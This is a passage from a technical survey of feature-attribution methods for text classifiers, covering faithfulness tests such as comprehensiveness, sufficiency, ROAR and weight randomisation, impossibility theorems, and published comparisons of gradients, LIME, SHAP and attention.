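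The measures assign different values to single words. The Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values of +0.30 and 0 and adds +0.80 for the pair. The total is 1.10, so these values can't be read as parts of the output. Faith-Shap uses the Kernel SHAP weights to fit a surrogate with terms for groups as well as single words. With pairs included, it recovers −0.10, −0.40 and +0.80 exactly. An interaction chart should therefore name the index it uses. The software library *shapiq* (2024) offers several.

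The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since a 300-word review has 44,850 pairs of words and about 4.5 million groups of three. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) trains one compact surrogate of the multilinear function and calculates both word scores and interactions from it. This is possible because the scores and interactions are all linear in that function.

SPEX, a method from 2025, assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible groups have much effect. It uses a pattern from coding theory to choose which words to hide, so it can identify the important groups from far fewer outputs than there are groups. This makes it practical to estimate interactions for inputs of hundreds of words. ProxySPEX, also from 2025, needs even fewer model calls. It trains an ensemble of small decision trees to predict the model's output from which words are visible, then extracts the interactions from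 the trees. It also assumes that when a large group of words matters, some of its smaller subsets usually matter too. It could therefore miss the interaction in a phrase whose parts have no effect on their own, like "not too shabby" in the earlier example. Both methods need only black-box access with numerical outputs.

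## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

There is no record of which words a trained classifier used, so most tests of faithfulness check what should follow if an explanation is right. Deleting the words it highlights should change the classifier's output, and scrambling the classifier's weights should change the explanation. Researchers can also plant an artificial word that decides the label, but then they know the right answer only for that word.

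### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Let *r* be the highest-scoring words and *f* the probability of the predicted label:

comprehensiveness = *f*(full text) − *f*(text without *r*)

sufficiency = *f*(full text) − *f*(*r* alone)

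High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the highlighted words lowered the classifier's confidence in its prediction. Sufficiency should be low, which means that the classifier is nearly as confident when given only those words. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a high score means that the words are not sufficient. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident without the words that the explanation identified as supporting its prediction.

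The table works out both measures for "not bad film", where the full text has a probability of 0.80.

| Highlighted words | Output without them | Comprehensiveness | Output with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| bad | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| film | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| not, bad | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |

"Not" and "bad" together have perfect sufficiency, but their comprehensiveness is less than half that of "not" alone, because deleting both words leaves a neutral text while deleting only "not" leaves a negative one. Among single words, "film" has the best sufficiency, although it has no effect on the classifier's output. On its own it gets a neutral 0.50, while "not" and "bad" each score lower. Either measure can rank the wrong words highest, so it is best to report both, for explanations of several lengths.

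The comprehensiveness of a single word is its occlusion score. If a test deletes one word per text and uses the same removal rule as occlusion, no other method can score higher than occlusion, so occlusion's top score is not evidence that it is faithful.

Attribution methods score every word, so the evaluator has to decide how many count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues used the average length of the human highlights in each dataset. They also averaged over several cut-offs, deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. If these deletions lower a probability of 0.90 by 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50, the score is 1.50 / 6 = 0.25, because the formula counts the untouched text as a sixth step with no drop. The same averaging works for sufficiency.

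### Deletion curves

A deletion curve shows the whole course of the removal instead of a few cut-offs:

1. Rank the words by their attribution scores.
2. Delete the top word, or the top few per cent, and record the output.
3. Continue down the ranking until no words remain.
4. Plot the output against the share of words deleted, and take the average height.

If the ranking is good, deleting the top words first should make the classifier's output fall early, which gives a low average. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the top words first, so a high average is good.

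For "not bad film", the six possible rankings give these curves:

| Order of deletion | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 deletions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| not, film, bad | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.375 |
| not, bad, film | 0.80, 0.10, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.475 |
| bad, film, not | 0.80, 0.40, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.525 |
| bad, not, film | 0.80, 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.550 |
| film, not, bad | 0.80, 0.80, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.550 |
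| film, bad, not | 0.80, 0.80, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.625 |

Each point on the curve measures a word's effect after every higher-ranked word has been deleted, which can differ greatly from its effect in the original text. The ranking with the best curve puts "film" above "bad" because, once "not" is deleted, "bad" counts against "positive", so deleting "bad" raises the output again.

Deletion curves also run the classifier on heavily shortened texts, where the out-of-distribution problem is worst. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on images. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on ordinary photographs to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A new classifier trained on images damaged in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived, and the first classifier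 failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues built their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), on this observation:

1. Explain every example in the training and test sets.
2. In each example, replace the top-scoring 10% of features with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the altered test set. Repeat this several times, because training is partly random.
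4. Do the same with larger shares, and with randomly chosen features.

The explanation method passes if removing the features it ranks highest lowers accuracy more than removing random features does. Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with all 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed steady until the useless features were gone.

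A drop in accuracy is good evidence that the removed features were informative, but the absence of a drop is ambiguous. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." An explanation may correctly highlight "great", but a model retrained without that word can use "liked" instead and stay just as accurate. Their recursive version of ROAR masks 10% of the tokens, retrains the model, computes new explanations from it, and uses them to choose the next 10% to mask. "Liked" should then rank highest and be masked in the next round. On one dataset of medical records, only the recursive version showed that gradients did better than random masking.

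They summarise the result as the area between two accuracy curves, divided by the largest possible area. Suppose accuracy is 90% with no tokens masked and 50% with all of them masked. With half masked, it is 80% for random masking and 65% for an explanation method. The area between the two curves is 7.5. The largest possible area, which assumes that accuracy drops to 50% as soon as masking begins, is 25. The score is 7.5 / 25 = 30%. A negative score means the method did worse than random masking.

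Madsen and colleagues tested the faithfulness of four kinds of explanation on eight datasets and found that none was consistently best. When used to explain RoBERTa's predictions, Integrated Gradients scored 56.7% on SNLI, the best of the methods tested, but −27.9% on a synthetic question-answering task where plain gradients scored 34.0%. Most methods were far better at separating the top 10% or 20% of tokens from the rest than at ranking the remaining tokens, which is a reason to show readers only the highest-scoring words.

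Because each round of retraining creates a new model, the test evaluates an explanation method on a type of model and a dataset, not on the particular model in use. It also requires explanations for the whole dataset, which Madsen and colleagues consider infeasible for SHAP. The pattern of masking can also leak the label. If "bad" is masked only in negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" is probably positive. The retrained model can learn this, which makes the explanation method look less faithful than it is.

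*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) raises a more basic objection, that an attribution can do well on ROAR without containing information about the model. Blurring a finished attribution map for an image cannot add such information, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter did so in 74. The paper also constructs a case in which the label depends on only one feature. A method that always removes that feature gets the best possible result, even though its output is the same whatever the model does. The equivalent for text would be a fixed list of sentiment words. Deleting "superb" and "awful" from every review would probably lower any retrained classifier's accuracy, but the list doesn't explain any of those classifiers.

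The shape of the removed area also matters. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random, accuracy was 71% if the missing pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed one rectangle. They did not test text, but the same probably applies there, so a method that highlights whole phrases should be compared with random phrases of the same length rather than with scattered words.

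### Randomizing the model's weights

The weight-randomization test catches explanations that hardly depend on what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, run it as follows:

1. Explain a prediction of the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and explain the same input again.
3. Continue layer by layer down to the input, which destroys everything the model learned.
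4. Compare each new explanation with the original, for example by the correlation between their rankings.

A variant randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. A related test shuffles the training labels and trains a new model until it has memorized over 95% of them. Explanations of that model should differ from those of a model that learned the real labels.

On images, plain gradients changed as they should when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, kept producing almost the same picture. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers were randomized, and the rankings of the scores stayed similar when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the scores' signs, but the correlation fell to zero almost at once when they included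 them.

The outline survives because both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the input stays visible in the explanation. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the test on a BERT sentiment classifier. There, Integrated Gradients did change, and its typical similarity to the original explanation was close to zero after the first layer was randomized. They suggest that positive and negative scores cancel when summed across a token's embedding, which removes the pattern of the input. They used only about ten sentences, so anyone relying on this result should rerun the test on their own classifier.

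Failing the test is a serious warning, but a method can fail it for more than one reason. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) collects evidence that the result can depend on the task and on whether the comparison uses signed scores, and argues that a method can fail even when it is sensitive to the weights. Passing proves little, because a program that printed new random scores each time would also pass. The test also requires permission to change the weights, so an outside auditor with black-box access cannot run it.

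### Comparing with random words

A comprehensiveness of 0.14 is not interpretable on its own, because deleting any words may lower the output. DeYoung and colleagues therefore scored random rankings as well as those from the explanation methods. The table gives their results, averaged over the cut-offs, for film reviews and for a version of SNLI with human highlights.

| Source of scores | Comprehensiveness, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Comprehensiveness, SNLI | Sufficiency, SNLI |
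|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On SNLI, the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than random words did, which the figure of 0.583 alone does not show. These results are averages over many texts, so they do not show whether the explanation of a given text was better than chance.

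*ICE*, from March 2026, turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its score is the share of the prediction that survives when only the highlighted words remain:

NSR = (*f*(*r* alone) − *f*(empty text)) / (*f*(full text) − *f*(empty text))

In the paper's example, a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.78 for "positive". With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left the probability is 0.72, and for an empty text it is 0.50, so the score is 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79. The test then continues:

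1. Draw 50 random sets with the same number of words as the explanation.
2. Alter the text in the same way for each set, and compute its score.
3. Report the win rate, the share of random sets that the explanation beats.
4. Compute a *p*-value, the probability of doing this well by luck: one plus the number of random sets that did at least as well, divided by 51.

If the explanation beats 46 of the 50 sets, its win rate is 92%. The paper calls this strong faithfulness, but the *p*-value is (1 + 4) / 51 = 0.098, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. One text is rarely enough for a firm conclusion, but the win rate becomes informative when averaged over hundreds of texts.

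The random sets undergo the same unnatural editing as the explanation, so much of the damage from odd input cancels out. But the score is just rescaled sufficiency and has the same weakness. In "not bad film", the one-word explanation "film" would score better than either "not" or "bad".

*ICE* applied the test to attention and gradient scores for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English datasets. The explanation was the top 20% of tokens. With deletion as the removal rule, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 settings, so the explanations did worse than random word choices. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients. Half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, which is hard to distinguish from chance, but some were much lower, such as 29.5% for gradient explanations of GPT-2 on SNLI. In the failures that the paper examines closely, the gradient method selected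 an opening word such as "a" but not "gorgeous" or "witty".

The paper also reports results for a second removal rule, which replaces the other words with text from other examples after filtering out words that give away the label. For Llama 3.2 on SNLI, the same attention explanations had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion but 42.6%, worse than random, under replacement. The win rate of gradient explanations for the same model barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. On long film reviews, win rates usually rose under replacement, and attention for Llama 3.2 went from 71.3% to 91.8%.

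A fall of 44 points is extreme. Across the 21 attention results on shorter texts, the median difference between the two rules was 1.7 points. The two rules will therefore often give similar results, but nobody can know in advance when they won't. Replacement isn't necessarily the more accurate rule either, because the borrowed text can carry its own sentiment.

When a language model classifies through a prompt, the prompt's wording also affects the test result, so each result applies only to the prompt used. The win rate of gradient explanations for GPT-2 on SNLI was 14.7% with one prompt and 68.6% with another.

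*ICE* also compared the win rates with human highlights for three of the models on SNLI. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value, so explanations that matched the human highlights were no more likely to be faithful. This is unsurprising for GPT-2, because its 31% accuracy with the standard prompt was no better than guessing among the three labels, and there is no reason to expect a model that is guessing to use the same evidence as people. The result still supports the earlier warning that agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

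For BERT on short reviews, 11.4% of LIME's explanations were significantly better than random, against 0% for gradients, attention and Integrated Gradients. With 100 random sets per text, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/101. Under the paper's correction for testing 500 texts at once, no text counts as significant unless at least 50 do, so a reported 0% means only that the share was under 10%.

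### Keeping the amount of retained information equal

A top-20% cut-off removes the same number of tokens for every method, but it ignores how far apart the scores are. "Soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the scores as probabilities. To measure soft sufficiency, the program keeps a token with a score of 0.9 nine times out of ten and otherwise replaces its embedding with zeros. To measure soft comprehensiveness, it replaces that token's embedding with zeros nine times out of ten.

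In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a bias in this procedure. Suppose one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both rank the tokens identically, but the first method keeps 1.5 tokens on average and the second keeps 1.07. The first may get better sufficiency just because it keeps more of the text.

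Their remedy is to choose a target share π and raise each method's scores to whatever power α makes their average equal to π:

(1/*m*) Σ *s*ᵢ^α = π

Here *m* is the number of tokens and *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*. With a target of 0.5, the first method needs no change. The second needs α = 0.5 (a square root), which turns its scores into 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The two methods then get the same result, as they should. Repeating the test for targets from 0 to 1 gives a curve. Good sufficiency at a low target means a few tokens provide most of the evidence.

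In tests on Llama and Mistral models, Huang and Chan's own attribution method did well on adjusted comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The adjustment makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the zeroed embeddings are still unnatural inputs, so the choice of removal rule still matters.

### What an attribution alone cannot establish

Every test so far checks explanations by running the model again. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a user can infer from the attribution alone. Their theorems cover methods that have both completeness, measured against the average output over one or more baseline inputs, and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated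 Gradients have both properties. The theorems also require that the feature can vary over an interval around its present value, and that the baseline gives some probability to values of that feature outside the interval. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as ordinary ReLU networks are.

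Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the feature's present value and any number φ, some model in the class has that behaviour and an attribution of φ for that feature. For example, suppose two models have a single feature *x*, with a baseline of 0 and a present value of 1. Model A outputs 0.8*x*. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls at a rate of 1, reaching 0.8 at *x* = 1. Completeness requires an attribution of +0.8 in both cases, but increasing *x* from its present value raises A's output and lowers B's.

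The main theorem follows from this. Suppose a user wants to decide from the attribution whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the output. Let sensitivity be the probability of recognising a rise and specificity the probability of recognising a fall, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A feature's attribution may be no more reliable than a coin toss for inferring how that feature affects the model's output. A positive attribution does not prove that increasing the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution does not prove that the output is insensitive to the feature. Knowing only that the model is a neural network does not make these inferences more reliable.

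This is a statement about guarantees, not proof that SHAP misleads on most real models. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of their experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images. None of the experiments used text.

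The theorems assume features that vary continuously, as embeddings do, but words are either present or absent. The same problem still arises for words. In "not bad film", for example, "bad" and "film" have the same Shapley value, although deleting "bad" changes the output and deleting "film" does not.

Attributions still have several narrower uses. They show how a model behaves if it is linear. Gradients reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. A complete attribution correctly divides the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, according to the method's own rule for sharing credit. It can also suggest which words to investigate.

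For everything else, the model itself can answer the question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that *n* random queries detect whether a single feature affects the output with no false alarms and a sensitivity of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ

where δ is the range of the feature, ε is the smallest effect that matters, and *L* is a limit on how fast the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number grows steeply with the number of features that vary together, and for ten features they need roughly 20,000. Finding out whether deleting one word changes the output takes only two.

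### Correlated features and retrained models

A 2026 theorem concerns what happens to a ranking when someone trains the model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, list three properties that people want from a ranking of features by overall importance:

- **Faithful:** it puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
- **Stable:** it stays the same when the model is retrained with another random seed.
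- **Complete:** it ranks every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.

A computer-checked proof shows that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two correlated features can swap places between equally good models. A complete ranking must put one of the pair first, say "refund" above "reimbursement", and a stable ranking must keep that order for every retrained model. But at least one retrained model relies more on "reimbursement", and the ranking is not faithful to that model.

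Retraining a model can reverse the importance order of two interchangeable features half of the time. Caraker and colleagues found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the importance scores of at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but it meant reporting interchangeable features as tied.

An explanation of one finished classifier can still be faithful and rank every word. The theorem rules out treating that ranking as a fact about the data or expecting it to hold after the next update. The average over many models describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but it may be wrong about the one model that handled a customer's complaint.

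### A minimal test sequence

Measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency for one text's explanation and 50 random sets takes about 100 model calls per removal rule. A few hundred texts are enough to judge a method on a small local classifier. With a paid interface, evaluators may have to use a smaller sample and accept a less certain result. Retraining tests are worth the computation mainly when choosing a method for a whole family of models.

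| Step | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the explanation with other random seeds, if the method uses them | Different words reach the top |
| 2 | Randomize the weights, if access allows, and explain the same texts again | Much the same words stay on top |
| 3 | Delete the top 10%, 20% and 50% of words, then keep only those words | Comprehensiveness is near zero or negative, or the kept words do not preserve the prediction |
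| 4 | Repeat step 3 with at least 50 random sets of the same size, using phrases if the explanation highlights phrases | The explanation beats about half of the random sets, or fewer |
| 5 | Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a second removal rule | The explanation beats random words under one rule only |
| 6 | Test the exact claim that the explanation will support, for example by deleting "refund" or replacing it with another word | The output barely moves, or moves the wrong way |

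## What comparisons of the methods on text classifiers found

Several studies have compared the main explanation methods on text classifiers, and their rankings conflict. In a 2020 study, gradient methods performed best. In a 2024 study, plain gradients did no better than chance, while Integrated Gradients and LIME performed best. Integrated Gradients ranked last in a 2025 test on a language model, where occlusion got a perfect score. Much of the conflict arises because methods with the same name can be run with different settings, and because the tests measure different qualities.

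### An average over five properties

Atanasova and colleagues ran the broadest early comparison in 2020. They trained three kinds of network from five random starting points each: BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words. The tasks were sentence pairs from SNLI, film reviews averaging 835 tokens, and tweets. People had marked the words that supported the label in all three datasets, and the study scored each method on five properties:

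1. **Human agreement:** whether the top-scoring words match the ones people marked.
2. **Confidence:** how well a simple model can predict the classifier's confidence from the gap between the attributions for different classes.
3. **Faithfulness:** how fast the classifier's performance falls as mask tokens replace the highest-scoring tokens, 10% at a time.
4. **Consistency between models:** whether two copies of a network that process a text in similar ways internally also get similar explanations.
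5. **Consistency between texts:** whether two texts that one network processes in similar ways get similar explanations.

The table gives the averages of the five properties for BERT, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
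| Gradient times input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

Atanasova and colleagues concluded that gradient methods were best overall. A gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations of network and task.

The two rows for gradient times input differ only in how they combine the products of gradient and embedding into one score. The usual score is the sum of the products. The mean divides that sum by the number of dimensions in the embedding, so it ranks tokens exactly as the sum does. The L2 norm ignores the signs of the products. If a token's products are 0.6, −0.25 and 0.1, the sum is 0.45, the mean 0.15 and the L2 norm 0.66. The L2 version did so well in 2020, but most papers use "gradient times input" to mean the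 sum, which did badly.

On sentence pairs, plain gradients scored almost as well with the mean (0.772) as with the L2 norm (0.781). Positive and negative entries should cancel in a mean, so the software probably took absolute values first, which makes the mean a scaled L1 norm. This detail may have misled Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who cited the study for its use of the mean. Their gradients found a single planted word in only 12% to 13% of texts, a failure that Bastings and colleagues attribute to the choice of the mean.

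A method can also have the highest average over five properties without being the most faithful. LIME has the highest average on sentence pairs, but its faithfulness score was 48.1, compared with 37.1 for the L2 version of gradient times input and 56.1 for random scores, where lower is better. LIME, occlusion and Shapley sampling were best at indicating the classifier's confidence, as expected of methods that calculate their scores from changes in its output.

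Occlusion scored 55.2 for faithfulness on sentence pairs, hardly better than random, even though it directly measures the effect of removing a token. This may be partly because occlusion replaced tokens with a value of zero, while the test replaced them with mask tokens.

### Planted words with a known answer

Bastings and colleagues built a test in which they knew the right answer, because they had trained the classifier to rely on artificial words. Their 2021 procedure has five steps:

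1. Add made-up words to the vocabulary, so that no original text contains them.
2. Copy some texts, insert the made-up words at random positions, and set each label by a fixed rule, whatever the text says. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Run both on a test set in which every text contains planted words.
5. Explain the first classifier's predictions and count how many of the top-ranked tokens are planted words.

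They used three rules. In the simplest, a single word decides the label. In the second, that word counts only if another word is also present. In the third, the order of two words decides the label. For the two-word rules, they also inserted just one of the words into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither word was enough by itself.

Step 4 is to check that the classifier really uses the planted words. Classifiers trained with them labelled over 99.9% of the test texts correctly on average, while those trained without them got 50%, no better than guessing. The rest of the text therefore gave no usable clue to the label. Average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points, so the networks had not learned only to detect the made-up words.

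The table averages results over three datasets: short film-review sentences, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Each figure is the share of top-ranked tokens that are planted words, based on the top token for the one-word rule and the top two for the others.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
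| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-token baseline | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient was clearly the best choice and ordinary gradient times input scored poorly, both of which confirm the 2020 result. For the LSTM, the ranking of methods was nearly reversed, and the gradient norm often found one of two planted words but missed the other. In toxic comments where one word counted only if a second was present, a reader would have had to go down the gradient norm's ranking to about the 26th token to find both.

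Tests that plant a single word can overstate how well a method works. In the LSTM, gradient times input found every planted word in the single-word tests, but its score fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when the label depended on a word and its context. Real classifiers also learn clues that span several words. Bastings and colleagues cite sentiment classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a review once it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" alone means nothing.

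On BERT, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline scored the same as gradient times input in every setting, with either 100 or 1,000 steps. This is probably because layer normalisation largely cancels the scaling of the embeddings along the line from zero to the text, so all the points on the line produce nearly the same ranking.

The study used one trained copy of each network and a single run, and it did not test SHAP or occlusion. Methods score well in it by finding one or two words that completely determine the label. That makes it a suitable test for debugging, but the evidence in an ordinary review is usually spread over many words.

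In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama language model with 1 billion parameters to answer with one fixed token whenever the prompt contained a trigger word, then measured the proportion of the attribution that fell on the trigger. Of the two versions of the model, the one that gave the fixed token more reliably in response to the trigger lost more of its other abilities.

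| Method | Reliable version | Less reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.669 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

Occlusion scored perfectly because it tests the non-trigger words while the trigger is present, and the model then gives its fixed answer whatever else the prompt contains. Shapley sampling also tests words while the trigger is hidden. Other words can then affect the probability of the fixed answer, so the method probably attributed some of the effect to them.

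Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same values, so the gap between their scores must come from the estimation. Lee and colleagues tested both on a small hand-built network that computes a logical AND of ten inputs. The average squared error was 0.355 for Kernel SHAP and 0.010 for Shapley sampling. Kernel SHAP's low score is therefore better evidence about how it was run than about Shapley values. Because Shapley sampling was so slow, its score comes from 100 prompts, compared with 1,000 for the other methods.

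Lee and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients failed because the points on its straight-line path don't correspond to any tokens. They didn't test the gradient norm, the best method for BERT in the earlier study. Their task is also closer to a hidden backdoor than to ordinary classification. The tiny scores for the less reliable model show that the result depends heavily on the model having learned the rule.

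### Documents stitched from several classes

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on texts made by joining sentences or short reviews that DistilBERT had classified correctly, half from the class to explain and half from other classes. This required neither made-up words nor removing text. Evidence for the class should lie in the half from that class, and evidence against it in the other half. The score is the share of the total attribution, in absolute value, that falls in the expected half.

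Suppose an explanation of "positive" assigns +0.6 and −0.1 within a positive sentence, and +0.1 and −0.4 within a negative one. The +0.6 and the −0.4 are in the right sentences, so the explanation scores (0.6 + 0.4) / 1.2 = 0.83. Attributions unrelated to the text score about 0.5. As a check, Mariotti and colleagues gave the network random weights, and the average score for Integrated Gradients dropped from 0.91 to 0.51.

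| Method | Film-review sentences | Long film reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, unknown-token baseline | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

These averages come from 1,202 to 7,014 stitched documents per dataset, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the top two methods and the rest. The result for plain gradients is still weak evidence against them, because Mariotti and colleagues reduced each gradient to its mean. The L2 norm would not have done well either, because its scores are the same for both classes of a two-class model. Any score in the right place for "positive" is therefore in the wrong place for "negative", and the two results average 0.5.

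DeepLIFT's result may be partly due to the software Mariotti and colleagues used, an explanation library called Captum. Lee and colleagues later found that Captum's version of DeepLIFT departs from the original design. DeepLIFT's inventors recommend a normalisation step for explanations of logits, but Captum applied it to probabilities instead. On one of Lee and colleagues' hand-built networks, following the original design reduced the error from 62.9 to zero.

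A positive review in a stitched document can contain real criticism, and the score counts finding it as an error. The test also can't detect when a method highlights the wrong words within the right sentence.

### How far the methods agree with one another

Explanations of the same prediction can look contradictory. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, the token "eastwood" in a film-review sentence got the highest score from the gradient norm, the lowest from LIME and gradient times input, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. Some of this conflict is only apparent, because a word that strongly opposes the label should have a large gradient norm and a very negative score under signed methods such as LIME and gradient times input.

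*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) measured how closely explanation methods agree on 500 texts from each of five datasets. It used Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The average τ among LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two forms of SHAP was 0.43 for an LSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT. At 0.11, two methods agree on the order of about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

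The drop in agreement was among the steepest for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which had a τ of 0.87 for the LSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT on film-review sentences. Even Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, which is built on it, averaged 0.82 for the LSTM and 0.48 for DistilBERT. A follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), also concludes that agreement depends on the architecture.

Much of this disagreement may concern words that barely affect the prediction. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words, and if only two words are important, 153 of the pairs compare two unimportant words. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) helps test this because some of its measures cover only the 11 highest-scoring words, about a quarter of an average text in its news dataset. For an LSTM classifier, gradients and gradient times input shared 61% of these words. Most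 pairs of methods, however, gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of them. LIME agreed with the other methods more closely than Kernel SHAP did, with rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 compared with 0.2 to 0.4.

That doesn't make LIME more faithful than Kernel SHAP. Neely and colleagues argue against judging a method by its agreement with others, as Jain and Wallace did in the dispute over attention weights. They point out that a ranking captures only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings can be equally faithful.

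Attribution methods can also agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored internal features of the small language model GPT-2 instead of words. The scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but all had correlations below 0.3 with the size of the effects when the researchers changed those features directly.

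### Comparisons on larger models

*ICE* (March 2026), the largest recent comparison of faithfulness across models, covers only gradients and attention weights. With deletion as the removal rule, attention had the higher win rate in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, including all seven on short film-review sentences. But gradients had the highest win rate in the study, 97.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on SNLI, where attention reached 85.2%.

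This agrees with the 2026 test described earlier, where averaged attention weights beat Integrated Gradients on another Llama model. It also limits how far the 2020 and 2021 results for BERT apply to other models, since neither study included attention weights or models of this kind. The ranking is not secure, though, because switching from deletion to borrowed text moved 5 of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold that *ICE* uses for positive evidence.

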